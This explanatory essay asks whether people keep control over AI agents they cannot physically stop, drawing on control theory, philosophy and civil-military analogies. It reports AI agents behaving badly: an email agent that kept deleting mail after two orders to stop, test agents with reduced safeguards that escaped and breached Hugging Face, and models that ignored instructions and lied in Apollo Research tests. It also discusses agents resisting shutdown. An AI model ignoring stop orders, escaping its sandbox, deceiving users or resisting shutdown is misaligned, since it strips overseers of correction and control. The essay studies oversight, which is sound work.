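# Whether humans keep meaningful control over AI agents they cannot physically stop

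## What it means that an AI agent cannot be physically stopped

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks through tools, accounts or machines with limited human involvement. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, while an agent with access to the mail account can send it itself. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for and whose directions it ought to follow. The term comes from the law on brokers, lawyers and others who act for someone else.

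Much of the debate about AI agents assumes that someone can switch off a misbehaving agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds the same assumption in legislation. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems, and a bill before the US Congress is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. But some agents may have no switch that anyone can use. Whether people can still control those agents depends partly on why no one can switch them off.

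AI agents vary in how much they do without people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts them by the role left to the user, defined as whoever issues the initial request. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and may pause it, but may have no way to take the work back. An approver hears from the agent only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can read the activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch that ends all activity.

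The essay treats these levels as a developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is, since even a very capable agent can ask before each step. The top level also helps explain why the off-switch matters so much, because under this scheme it is the only control an observer has.

### Switching off and giving orders

A physical stop halts an AI agent by acting on its hardware, power or connections, so it works whatever the agent does, whereas an order to stop works only if the agent responds.

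In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an AI agent to stop and it did not. She was running OpenClaw, an agent that handles its user's email and calendars, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting the mail, and carried on after she ordered it to stop twice, in different words. In her post of 23 February, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the machine, where she killed the processes. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the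 agent on a small "toy" list first, but her full inbox was so large that the instruction to check with her failed.

Killing the processes was a physical stop, whether or not anyone unplugged the machine, because it did not require the agent's cooperation. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but its user can learn little from that about what it would do with the next large inbox. One incident cannot show how often agents ignore orders, but this one shows that an order can fail while a physical stop works, provided the machine is close enough to run to.

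Perez explains why a stop of this kind can succeed whatever an AI model produces. The model only ever issues a request, say to send an email. A separate program holds the mail account and carries the request out. That program is conventional software, so somebody can revoke its password, close its account or cut its connection. The trouble is that the parts of one agent often sit with different firms. Perez identifies at least six places where someone could halt a running agent, and a halt at any one of them leaves something behind. (The deployer, in his terms, is the firm that puts the agent to work.)

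| Place of the halt | What a halt there leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued may still run | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program may turn to another tool | Deployer |
| The server that runs the program | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The program keeps running, with requests already out | Model provider |
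| The processors | Export controls govern who may acquire them, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Logs may suffer damage, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts recalls a message or reverses a payment that has already gone out.

### Why a physical stop may be missing

The plainest reasons an AI agent cannot be physically stopped are distance and copying. A principal may have no access to the building where the agent runs, and a program that stops on one server can start again on another. Copies are also hard to count. US regulators have ordered companies, including the photo app company Everalbum, to delete models built on unlawfully collected data, but an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model is gone. Perez notes that these orders rely on the company's own sworn statement.

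An agent can act too quickly for a working off switch to stop it in time. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its principal can read the confirmations. The principal can halt the agent only after the trades are made, and reversing them is slow, costly and incomplete.

Some agents can be stopped but shouldn't be, at least not abruptly, because people depend on them. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and also to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off-switch may not suffice. "Cannot" is looser here than it is for agents that are too distant or too fast to stop. It means that stopping the agent would do more harm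 than anyone is willing to accept, and preparing a fallback can reduce that harm.

Sometimes the person who needs to stop an agent has no right to do so, or cannot tell whose agent it is. Perez imagines an agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. A related real case occurred in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end" and that some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed without authorisation. *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the company had contained the intrusion but was still investigating.

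Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, Perez writes. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Some 1,200 of them had been taking part in an internal test of cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. They got out of the test environment, and about 700 compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face could see the harm but had no control over the agents, and OpenAI, which ran the test, had not yet connected the harm with them. Hugging Face was still able to end the intrusion without access to the agents.

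Finally, an agent may resist being stopped. Experimenters have produced this behaviour in controlled tests, and theorists have given reasons to expect it of some systems, but Perez found only two cases among the 1,213 incidents he analysed, all of which predate the events at Hugging Face. Resistance gets the most attention from theorists and is arguably the hardest obstacle to remedy. It is also the only one of the five that implies a fault in how the agent behaves towards those trying to stop it. An agent can be distant, copied, fast, damaging to interrupt or of unknown ownership and still halt at once when its principal tells it to.

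### From the escalator to the agent

People have long had to stop dangerous machinery. Perez compares four kinds of stop by asking what someone can halt, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is visible, anyone may press it, and stopping the escalator is generally safe. Even so, at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. A process plant such as a refinery is harder to stop, because it holds material under heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release operators want to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut it down in a set order.

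Railways add a coordination problem, because stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. In 1933, pulling the alarm handle in a British carriage was still supposed to stop the train. On current carriages, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. Passengers can no longer stop the train themselves, but this is hardly a loss of control over the train, because the alarm reaches a driver who can brake.

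Agentic AI can present all these difficulties at once. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each halt part of the system, but none of them can halt all of it, and no single body has the authority to order a full halt. Perez adds that a capable agent may act to prevent people from stopping it, which no earlier machine could do; a train resists stopping only through its momentum. He does not strictly rank the four kinds. The plant and the railway are difficult to stop in different ways, and an actual system can combine features of several kinds.

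### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also looked at what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by a non-profit. Its May 2026 snapshot yielded 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set, although he had already reviewed disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

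In 972 of these incidents, roughly 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. A company's withdrawal of a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 241 incidents the system was stopped, usually by an institution (a company, an agency, a court or an infrastructure provider). Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for 32 of these stops.

An AI agent can lack a stop even when one is possible. Perez coded 972 incidents and found none in which a stop was infeasible even in principle. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop, and 126 lacked the technology.

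With agentic systems, by contrast, incidents where a stop was possible but absent more often lacked technical capacity (30) than legal authority (5). This seems to support, though only weakly, the worry that agents are outpacing the means of stopping them, since 23 of the 30 incidents involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Perez had not registered this breakdown in advance, and it relies on his classification by autonomy, which he considers his least reliable. Agentic systems were also stopped in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for non-agentic tools, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that agents cannot be stopped.

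The broader findings also have limits. A catalogue of failures misses many successful stops that nobody reported, so the 80 percent figure describes reported harms and is weak evidence about AI systems in general. Before Perez resolved the differences between the two models' labels, they matched on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on feasibility in only about 60 percent. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the labels matched and changed five. The share of legal gaps is large partly because he counted deepfakes and similar content harms as cases where law was missing. A reader who thinks reliable screening of such content is technically infeasible would count many of them as technical gaps instead.

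### An agent that keeps the books

Most of these obstacles can occur together in an ordinary business. A small accountancy firm, for example, might use an agent to keep the accounts of several hundred clients. The agent runs on rented servers in several countries, with copies that take over when one server fails. It records invoices, pays wages, files tax returns, and pays its own hosting bills from an account the firm opened for it.

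If the firm's owner wants to stop the agent, she has no single machine to switch off. Its hosting companies operate under different countries' laws, and each knows it only as a customer that pays on time. If one company closes its server, the work moves to another. Payments may go out within a minute, before she has read the first one, and if she did halt every copy at once, some of her clients' employees would not be paid.

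The example leaves open whether the agent resists. It may stop when she tells it to, finish the payroll and then stop, or keep going anyway, like the agent in Yue's inbox. The clients can still close their bank accounts to it, much as Hugging Face could deal with an intruder without knowing who owned it. The firm, as the agent's principal, can no longer halt it by force, but it is unclear whether the firm has lost control of the agent or only one means of control.

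## What control is, and why it is not the same as strength

Whether the accountancy firm has lost control of its bookkeeping agent, or only one means of controlling it, depends on what control is. Someone can be strong enough to overpower a thing without being able to control it. A person who can crush a car with a bulldozer may still have no way of driving it to the airport. Similarly, killing an agent's processes stops the agent, which may be just what the owner needs, but it can't make the agent correct an invoice or finish the payroll.

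### Causing and controlling

The philosopher Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, argued that causing something is different from controlling it, using the contrast between ballistic flight and remote control. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet to land where it does, but can't change its course once it has left the barrel. The pilot of a drone also causes it to fly, but controls where it goes because they can turn it round or call it back.

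Dennett's definition of control, quoted in Gentry's *Extended Control Systems* (2020), makes the difference more exact. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state A wants, out of the states B can normally be in. A's control is incomplete to the extent that B is capable of states A cannot put it in. The "wants" need not be human, so a camera's autofocus can control its lens.

In engineering, a degree of freedom is an independent way in which a thing can move or vary. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that each one is "an opportunity for control". In his lecture, he said that if a drone has more degrees of freedom than its operator has buttons and joysticks, the extra ones are out of control. Similarly, if an owner approves every payment her bookkeeping agent makes but has no say in what it writes to clients, she controls only the payments.

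Someone can also be in control while doing nothing. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes this to show that a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it. The driver's control depends on what would happen if he wanted a change. If he were asleep, he would have no control, but the car might take exactly the same path, so nobody could tell the difference from the path alone.

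*The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) describes two objections from another philosopher, Alfred Mele. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he decided to intervene. He never decides to, and Mele concludes that he is coasting on purpose although he is in no position to intervene. In the second, a reckless driver has resolved to coast no matter what, so he is coasting on purpose without being prepared to intervene. Carter replies to the second objection that being prepared to intervene can mean being able to, and that the reckless driver might still brake if he saw his family in the road.

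Mele argues against Frankfurt's account of what makes behaviour purposive, and he may be right about that. His cases are weaker evidence against the idea that control depends on what would happen if the driver decided differently. The demon's victim may be coasting on purpose, but he has no control over the car, because it would keep going whatever he decided. The reckless driver has control, because the brakes would work if he pressed them, but he chooses not to. Writers on responsibility also discuss stricter notions, such as guidance control and meaningful human control, which require more than working brakes.

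A single success is also not enough for control, since it could be luck. Gentry uses the philosopher Josh Shepherd's account, in which control depends on how closely someone's behaviour matches their aim, and whether it would still match across a large and well-chosen set of other circumstances. The success must also come about in the way such successes normally do. On this account, control comes in degrees. Any control Summer Yue had over her email agent covered small inboxes but not large ones.

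These points lead to a working definition of control. A person controls a system to the extent that it would act as directed across a range of directions and circumstances, and that the person can see and correct the result. Seeing and correcting the result matters because nobody can say in advance what an agent should do about every invoice. A person who gives an order and never learns the result cannot correct it, and so is closer to the rifleman than to the pilot.

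### What more force can and cannot do

The definition does not mention strength, but strength might still be what decides whether a system does as directed. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs steer a system over time, gives a more exact answer. Its standard model is

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the quantities that describe the system and x′ their rates of change. A describes how they change by themselves, u is the input that the controller chooses, and B gives the places where the input enters. Take a system with two quantities, where A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, it is

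x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = 2x₂

Without any input, both quantities grow. The controller can push on x₁ as hard as they like, but this has no direct or indirect effect on x₂, because neither u nor x₁ appears in the second equation. The solution is x₂(t) = x₂(0)e²ᵗ whether the input is one or a million, so after one unit of time x₂ is about 7.4 times its initial size.

If the first quantity also feeds into the second, so that x₂′ = x₁ + 2x₂, the controller can steer both to any chosen values with the same input, because it can move the second through the first. Engineers can check this with Rudolf Kalman's test. For a system of this size, the test compares B with AB, and the controller can steer everything if the two point in different directions. B is (1, 0) in both systems. AB is also (1, 0) in the original system, but the added connection changes it to (1, 1).

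Blocking an agent's payments, even completely, gives a firm no influence over what the agent writes to clients, unless the agent's letters depend in some way on the payments.

So far the input could be any size. Real controllers have limits, and with limits, strength matters again. Suppose a single quantity grows by itself, x′ = x + u, and u can be at most 1 in either direction. If x starts above zero, the strongest push back toward zero is u = −1, which gives x′ = x − 1. Under that push, x shrinks if it starts below 1, stays in place at exactly 1, and keeps growing above 1. The same holds in reverse for negative values, so the controller can bring x back to zero only if |x| starts below 1. At full push, this takes about 0.7 units of time from x = 0.5 and about 2.3 from x = 0.9, which is closer to the limit.

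A stronger controller can bring the quantity back to zero from further away. Doubling the largest possible input raises the limit from 1 to 2. But if the quantity starts at 0.01 and grows unopposed, it reaches 1 after 4.6 units of time and 2 after 5.3, so doubling the input allows only 0.7 more units of delay. A controller with half the strength that starts 0.7 units sooner faces a quantity half as large, and takes just as long to bring it back to zero.

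Acting early can therefore make up for weakness if the disturbance grows from something small and there is time to act. How much time there is depends on how long a unit lasts. If a bookkeeping error compounds over weeks, 0.7 of a unit may be several days, which is enough for a careful owner to act. With Perez's portfolio-selling agent, 0.7 of a unit may pass before anyone has looked at a screen.

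Something can also apply a lot of force and control very little. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022) imagines setting a thermostat to 90°F and then switching on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot because the furnace makes up for the cooling. A more powerful air conditioner would make the furnace work harder but barely change the temperature.

But tsvibt gives superiority a larger role than these examples suggest. In what the essay calls "cybernetic control", one party sets a criterion that another applies in its own work, as when someone gives orders or regulates an industry. The first party is mostly superior to the second, but not in everything, or it would have no reason to delegate. Superiority includes how broadly and creatively a party controls other things. Asking a free person to do something does not qualify, because the person can refuse and the one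 asking is not superior to them. On this view, people might control a narrow agent but only make requests of a broadly capable one.

The worry is fair, but superiority is still not part of what control is. The essay presents cybernetic control as one common form among several, and explains that it is common because superiority makes delegating easier and more effective. That is a reason to expect capable agents to be harder to direct, but comparing a particular agent's abilities with its principal's does not settle whether it would do as directed.

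### Having enough responses

A controller also needs a wide enough range of possible actions. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set out this idea in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its requirements for being in control.

Something knocks a dial into one of six positions. The operator can see where it is and wants it to end at 1 every time, but she can only leave it alone or turn it forward three places, which takes it from 1 to 4 or from 4 round to 1. If she leaves it alone at 1, 2 and 3 and turns it from 4, 5 and 6, it ends at 1, 2 or 3. No policy leaves fewer than three possible outcomes, because she must use one of her two responses for at least three of the six disturbances, and three different positions treated the same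 way end up as three different positions. In general, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To get the dial to 1 every time, she would need six responses.

The bound holds as long as, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A reset button that sent the dial to 1 from any position would break this condition, and the operator could then manage with that one response.

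A physical stop halts the machine whatever the agent was doing, so the person using it needs almost no understanding of the agent. This helps explain why an off switch is so attractive. Someone without one has to tell apart the situations the agent can be in and have a suitable response to each, or else reduce the number of situations that can arise.

Chin and colleagues add that variety depends on more than the number of responses. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard, but that power is of little use if the system reads the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Engineers may build a heater to cope with extreme cold and then configure it never to run at full power, in which case the configured limit determines how much heat it produces in a blizzard. The stops that Perez found available but unused are another example of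 this difference.

People can therefore lose control without anyone else gaining it. For example, courts might receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that they could no longer tell it from genuine evidence. They would have lost control because they could not keep up with the fake evidence, even though no AI system had overpowered them or taken over their work.

### Setting goals and reaching them

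Chin and colleagues wrote their preprint partly because, in their view, much of the literature on "loss of control" to AI never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals and achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and the person must be able to reach them reliably. Someone who wins the lottery has reached a goal but doesn't have control, because they couldn't do it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will almost certainly happen whatever anyone does.

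They give four requirements for control. The person or group must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and sense again. They need requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the range of situations that can arise. Finally, if others do part of the work, their goals must be aligned closely enough with the overall goal.

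The owner of the accountancy firm could meet all four without an off switch. She can decide that suppliers should be paid later. If she can read the accounts, she can see whether the agent has made the change, and she can order a correction if it hasn't. She needs enough different orders to deal with the mistakes it might make, and the agent has to be working towards the firm's ends. Intervening is the weak step, because if the agent ignores her orders, she can act only through the banks, the clients and the hosting companies.

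Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. In an example from Chin and colleagues, strict rules keep a delivery company's truck drivers aligned with its aims but leave them fewer options when bad weather closes a road. In later work that Chin and colleagues cite, Di Nucci calls this kind of problem the "control paradox", in which an organisation may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one.

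This is one reason Chin and colleagues want anyone discussing control to say who is in control and at what level. The delivery company controls whether the parcels arrive on time, while the driver controls the truck. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A person can even control a goal without controlling one of the smaller goals that contribute to it. Gentry's photographer, for example, controls whether the autofocus is on, and the autofocus controls the lens, so he gets a sharp picture of a sprinter without setting the focus himself.

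Different parties also control different things around the bookkeeping agent. Its owner may control when wages go out, a hosting company controls whether one server stays on, and each client controls its own bank account. Similarly, Hugging Face controlled its own infrastructure but not the agents that broke into it. Saying only that "humans" had or lacked control in that case would leave out most of what happened.

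### Getting what one wants from an agent nobody can direct

If control is defined by people's goals, humans may not need control over AI systems at all. Chin and colleagues do not require it. They want to show how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about, such as the food supply, even without direct control over AI. This raises the question of whether people could be in control while an agent they cannot direct supplies everything they want.

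A town could get all its food from AI agents that no resident or official can direct, and still receive good food every morning. If the food arrives whatever the residents do, then by Chin and colleagues' definition they don't control it, just as they don't control the sunrise.

The difference shows when the residents change their minds, for example by deciding to eat less meat. If the agents go on delivering the same food, the residents have lost the ability to reset their goal. If the deliveries change because the residents asked, the residents can direct the agents, at least on this. The residents may instead start buying vegetables from nearby farmers, which gives them control of their diet but not of the agents. People can therefore keep control of an outcome without controlling the agent that usually provides it, as long as they have another way to get it.

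The case is harder if the agents predict what residents want and deliver it before anyone asks. When residents' tastes change, the food changes too, without anyone ordering it. The residents might well count as in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they set goals and reliably reach them. But they would not control the agents under the working definition, because nobody could correct the agents if their predictions went wrong.

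Chin and colleagues' definition concerns whether people can run their lives, while the working definition concerns control of one particular system. Relying only on the first is risky, because the town might seem to be in control until the predictions failed. But demanding command of every system people depend on would be excessive, since most people live well without being able to direct a foreign railway or the company that grows their wheat.

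Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the two. They define meaningful human agency as people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This does not require people to supervise every action. They also separate how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. A town that hands its food supply to agents for a year may have little influence that year but a good chance of regaining it. In their view, the loss is existential when people permanently lose the means to revise those arrangements.

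### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux, of the US research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure this collective kind of agency. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

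In a committee of five that votes by majority, for example, any three members are a minimal coalition, and there are ten such trios. If AI agents take two of the seats, only one trio is entirely human, but the agents still can't pass anything without a human vote. If they take a third seat, no trio is entirely human, and one consists only of agents. A minimal coalition still has three members, but the agents can now decide everything by themselves.

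Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency: fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may shape which options people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes the third, control over the agenda, as the most subtle. Counting the humans on a committee would not detect it. If an agent cuts forty options down to three before the committee sees them, a committee of five humans can't choose any of the other thirty-seven.

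In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice and nobody outside it can affect the outcome. That coalition could be one human dictator, so whether people have lost power to AI depends on who or what is in it. Boudreaux has the AI case in mind and says it might be irreversible, because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

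Boudreaux suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, as Frankfurt's driver illustrates. Someone who never overrides an agent may be watching closely and agreeing with it, or may have stopped paying attention. A falling override rate is more informative when the time to decide is also shrinking, because that suggests people could not have stepped in.

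The model also covers only part of what control requires. It concerns who decides, which corresponds to setting goals in Chin and colleagues' account. Even if every member of a committee were human, so that humans made up every decisive coalition, the agent carrying out the committee's decisions could still do something else. So far the model is a proposal for measurement, and RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply it to new AI models.

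### Whether complex systems can only be perturbed

Some theorists doubt that anyone controls complex systems at all. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue that political systems and public discourse reproduce themselves according to their own organisation. In their view, outsiders cannot instruct such a system. They can only "perturb" it, and its organisation determines what follows. Watson and Brezovec regard control as a fantasy and recommend "attunement" instead, which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its own logic.

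Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control as they understand it. The delivery company also leaves the driving to its drivers, but influences their choices by setting limits and offering a bonus for reaching a delivery target. If someone can observe a system and reliably get what they want by intervening, Chin and colleagues call that control, however imperfect. Giving up the word would leave no way to distinguish people who can steer a system from those who can't. They see the disagreement as, in a sense, one of framing.

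The reply is convincing about what control means. If a controller had to determine everything a system does, the shepherd and the delivery company would not count as controllers, and perhaps neither would the drone pilot in a strong wind. But part of the disagreement is about facts, because some systems respond to outside influence more reliably than others. Watson and Brezovec may be right that nobody can steer public discourse very successfully, while a delivery company gets most of its parcels to the right address every day.

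An instruction to an AI agent could also count as a perturbation, since the agent's training affects how it responds. Giving instructions would be control if different instructions led to correspondingly different behaviour, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, and if the person giving them could tell when this had failed.

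## Means of control that do not depend on force

Chin and colleagues point out that governments and school teachers can be in control without the physical interventions that engineers' definitions of control assume. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the governed are always stronger than their rulers, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", meaning what people think of their government. He applied this even to the most despotic and military regimes.

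A principal who can't physically stop an AI agent is the weaker party and has to rely on how the agent and those around it respond. Functional means of control work this way, directing an agent through its responses, its resources or its standing with others. They include commands, supplies (money, computing power and credentials), rewards and penalties, authority, permissions that lapse unless someone renews them, and the power to retrain or replace the agent.

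### Commands

A principal can command an agent just by sending a message, and the agent may act on it within seconds. The expense comes earlier, when a developer trains the agent to follow its principal's instructions. That training leads the agent to comply even if it would face no penalty for disobeying. Theorists have also built formal models of when an agent would have reason to comply, but today's agents do so mainly because of their training.

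Developers can't be sure exactly what their training has produced. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) notes that an AI system can usually learn to achieve a clearly defined goal, but that nobody can reliably determine how it will do so.

Commands stop working if they don't reach the agent, or if it loses track of them. According to TMTPost (2026), Summer Yue's email agent deleted more than 200 emails even though she had told it to check with her first. The same report describes a developer who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clean up some project files. A space in a file path led the agent to the wrong target, and what it deleted could not be recovered. The agent was apparently trying to do what its user had asked, so making it more obedient would not have helped.

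An AI agent can also disobey a command because it conflicts with another goal. In tests by Apollo Research, AI models with conflicting goals sometimes ignored their users' instructions and lied about it. Timothy B. Lee notes in his 2025 essay for Understanding AI, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, that the researchers had contrived the situations and did not find that such behaviour was common in ordinary use.

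### Money, computing and credentials

An agent needs a server to run on, and it may need money, passwords and access to other people's systems. Whoever supplies these can limit what it does. These limits work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. For example, a bank's computer will reject a payment without valid credentials however the agent was trained. Revoking a password can take seconds, while ending a hosting contract may take weeks.

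The usual advice is to give an agent only the access it needs for its task, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Lee came to prefer this to approving each action. When he tried Claude Code, a programming agent, it kept asking for permission to run commands that he often didn't understand, so he got tired of this and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He was reassured that the agent could only reach files in its working folder.

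Some programming agents run each task on its own isolated virtual machine. Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to employees, who do many different jobs in a week and need access for all of them. A firm can start a new copy of an agent for each task and delete it afterwards.

People can't control an agent through its supplies if it can get them elsewhere or had too much access to begin with. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 may be a case of too much access. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two accounts of it. One is that hundreds of agents formed something like a society and attacked the outside world, and the other is that it was an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges.

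If the second account is right, the incident is a reason to apply least privilege more strictly, but it also shows that a leading developer failed to do so in a test where it knew the agents had reduced safeguards. The evidence is also hard to check because, as Rao notes, it includes more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for human investigators to read.

### Rewards and penalties

Rewards and penalties can control something stronger than the people in charge of it, such as an army. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) describes the difficulty of keeping a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. His later book, *Armed Servants* (2005), treats civilians as principals and soldiers as their agents. On this theory, whether soldiers obey depends on whether they expect civilians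 to catch and punish misbehaviour.

Suppose an officer would gain something worth 10 to him by disobeying and lose something worth 50 if punished. If he weighs nothing else, he obeys as long as the chance of punishment is more than one in five, since a fifth of 50 is 10. If the penalty doubles to 100, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. But if nobody can find out what he did, no penalty will deter him. Civilians therefore have to monitor officers as well as punish them.

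Rewards and penalties can control an agent only if its behaviour depends on what it stands to gain or lose. A fine paid by an accountancy firm costs the firm's bookkeeping agent nothing. Training may have made the agent sensitive to its own account balance or to the prospect of more work, but the firm would have to check whether it has.

Penalties can also influence the people who use agents. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them. A reply under Lee's essay, apparently by Lee, says the profession learned from this to double-check. Companies may respond to penalties too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

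Rewards and penalties are often slow, because someone has to notice what happened and decide how to respond. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reserves "control" for preventing failures and mostly uses "oversight" for detection, repair and incentives for future prevention. The two overlap, since a penalty announced in advance may prevent the first offence. But once the bookkeeping agent has sent a payment to the wrong supplier, a penalty can only affect later payments.

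### Authority and norms

Soldiers may also obey because they think civilians have the right to command them. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver on the democratic principle that civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they are less expert. A defence minister may know less about tanks than any of her generals and be unable to overpower them, but she still has the right to give them orders.

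Authority requires a recognised position and a way to show that an order comes from it. Soldiers, for example, can then act on an order at once, although the norm of obeying such orders may have taken generations to establish. Authority weakens when people stop accepting it or when a rival claims the same position.

It is hard to tell how much civilian control of the military comes from norms. Samuel Huntington, a theorist of civil–military relations, thought civilians had to respect the military as a separate profession to keep control of it. But American civilians kept control during the Cold War even though, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that they habitually intruded into military matters.

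Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, find that most American generals and admirals support civilian control in principle but have thought little about how it works. This suggests that the norm is strong enough for them to take it for granted. The finding doesn't show that the norm would hold without the monitoring and punishment Feaver describes, because these officers have served under both.

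For an AI agent, authority determines whose commands count. A developer can train it to follow its principal's instructions and ignore a stranger's, even if the stranger's look more sensible. Authority also affects how people and firms deal with the agent. If the owner of an accountancy firm that uses the agent tells her bank that it no longer acts for her, the bank may stop taking its instructions, which limits what the agent can do even though she has sent it no command.

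### Permissions that lapse

A controller can give an agent a permission that expires unless the controller renews it. The agent then loses the permission if no message arrives, whereas a stop command has to reach the agent to work.

People can rarely reach a spacecraft after launch to switch it off or repair it. Engineers can program it to enter a safe state when no commands have arrived for a set time, so that it suspends its normal work and waits for contact from Earth. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the same idea for AI systems, with fail-safes that default to a safe state when something goes wrong. They also suggest circuit breakers, which halt operations automatically when some measurement crosses a safety threshold.

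A shorter permission lapses sooner but must be renewed more often. If the bookkeeping agent's permission to make payments lasts 24 hours and the owner changes her mind just after renewing it, she may have to wait a whole day for it to lapse. A ten-minute permission cuts the longest wait to ten minutes, but she would have to renew it 144 times a day. She would probably soon have a program renew it, much as Lee gave his programming agent blanket permission. The agent would then keep its permission even if she fell ill or stopped paying attention.

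It also matters who checks the time limit. If the bank checks it, the bank can refuse a payment after the permission has expired, whatever the agent does. If the agent's own program checks it, the limit is closer to a command given in advance, and a copy of the program without the check would keep acting after the limit. In either case, a permission may lapse by accident. A spacecraft can usually wait, but if the owner's phone is broken on payday, her clients' employees won't get their wages.

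### Retraining and replacement

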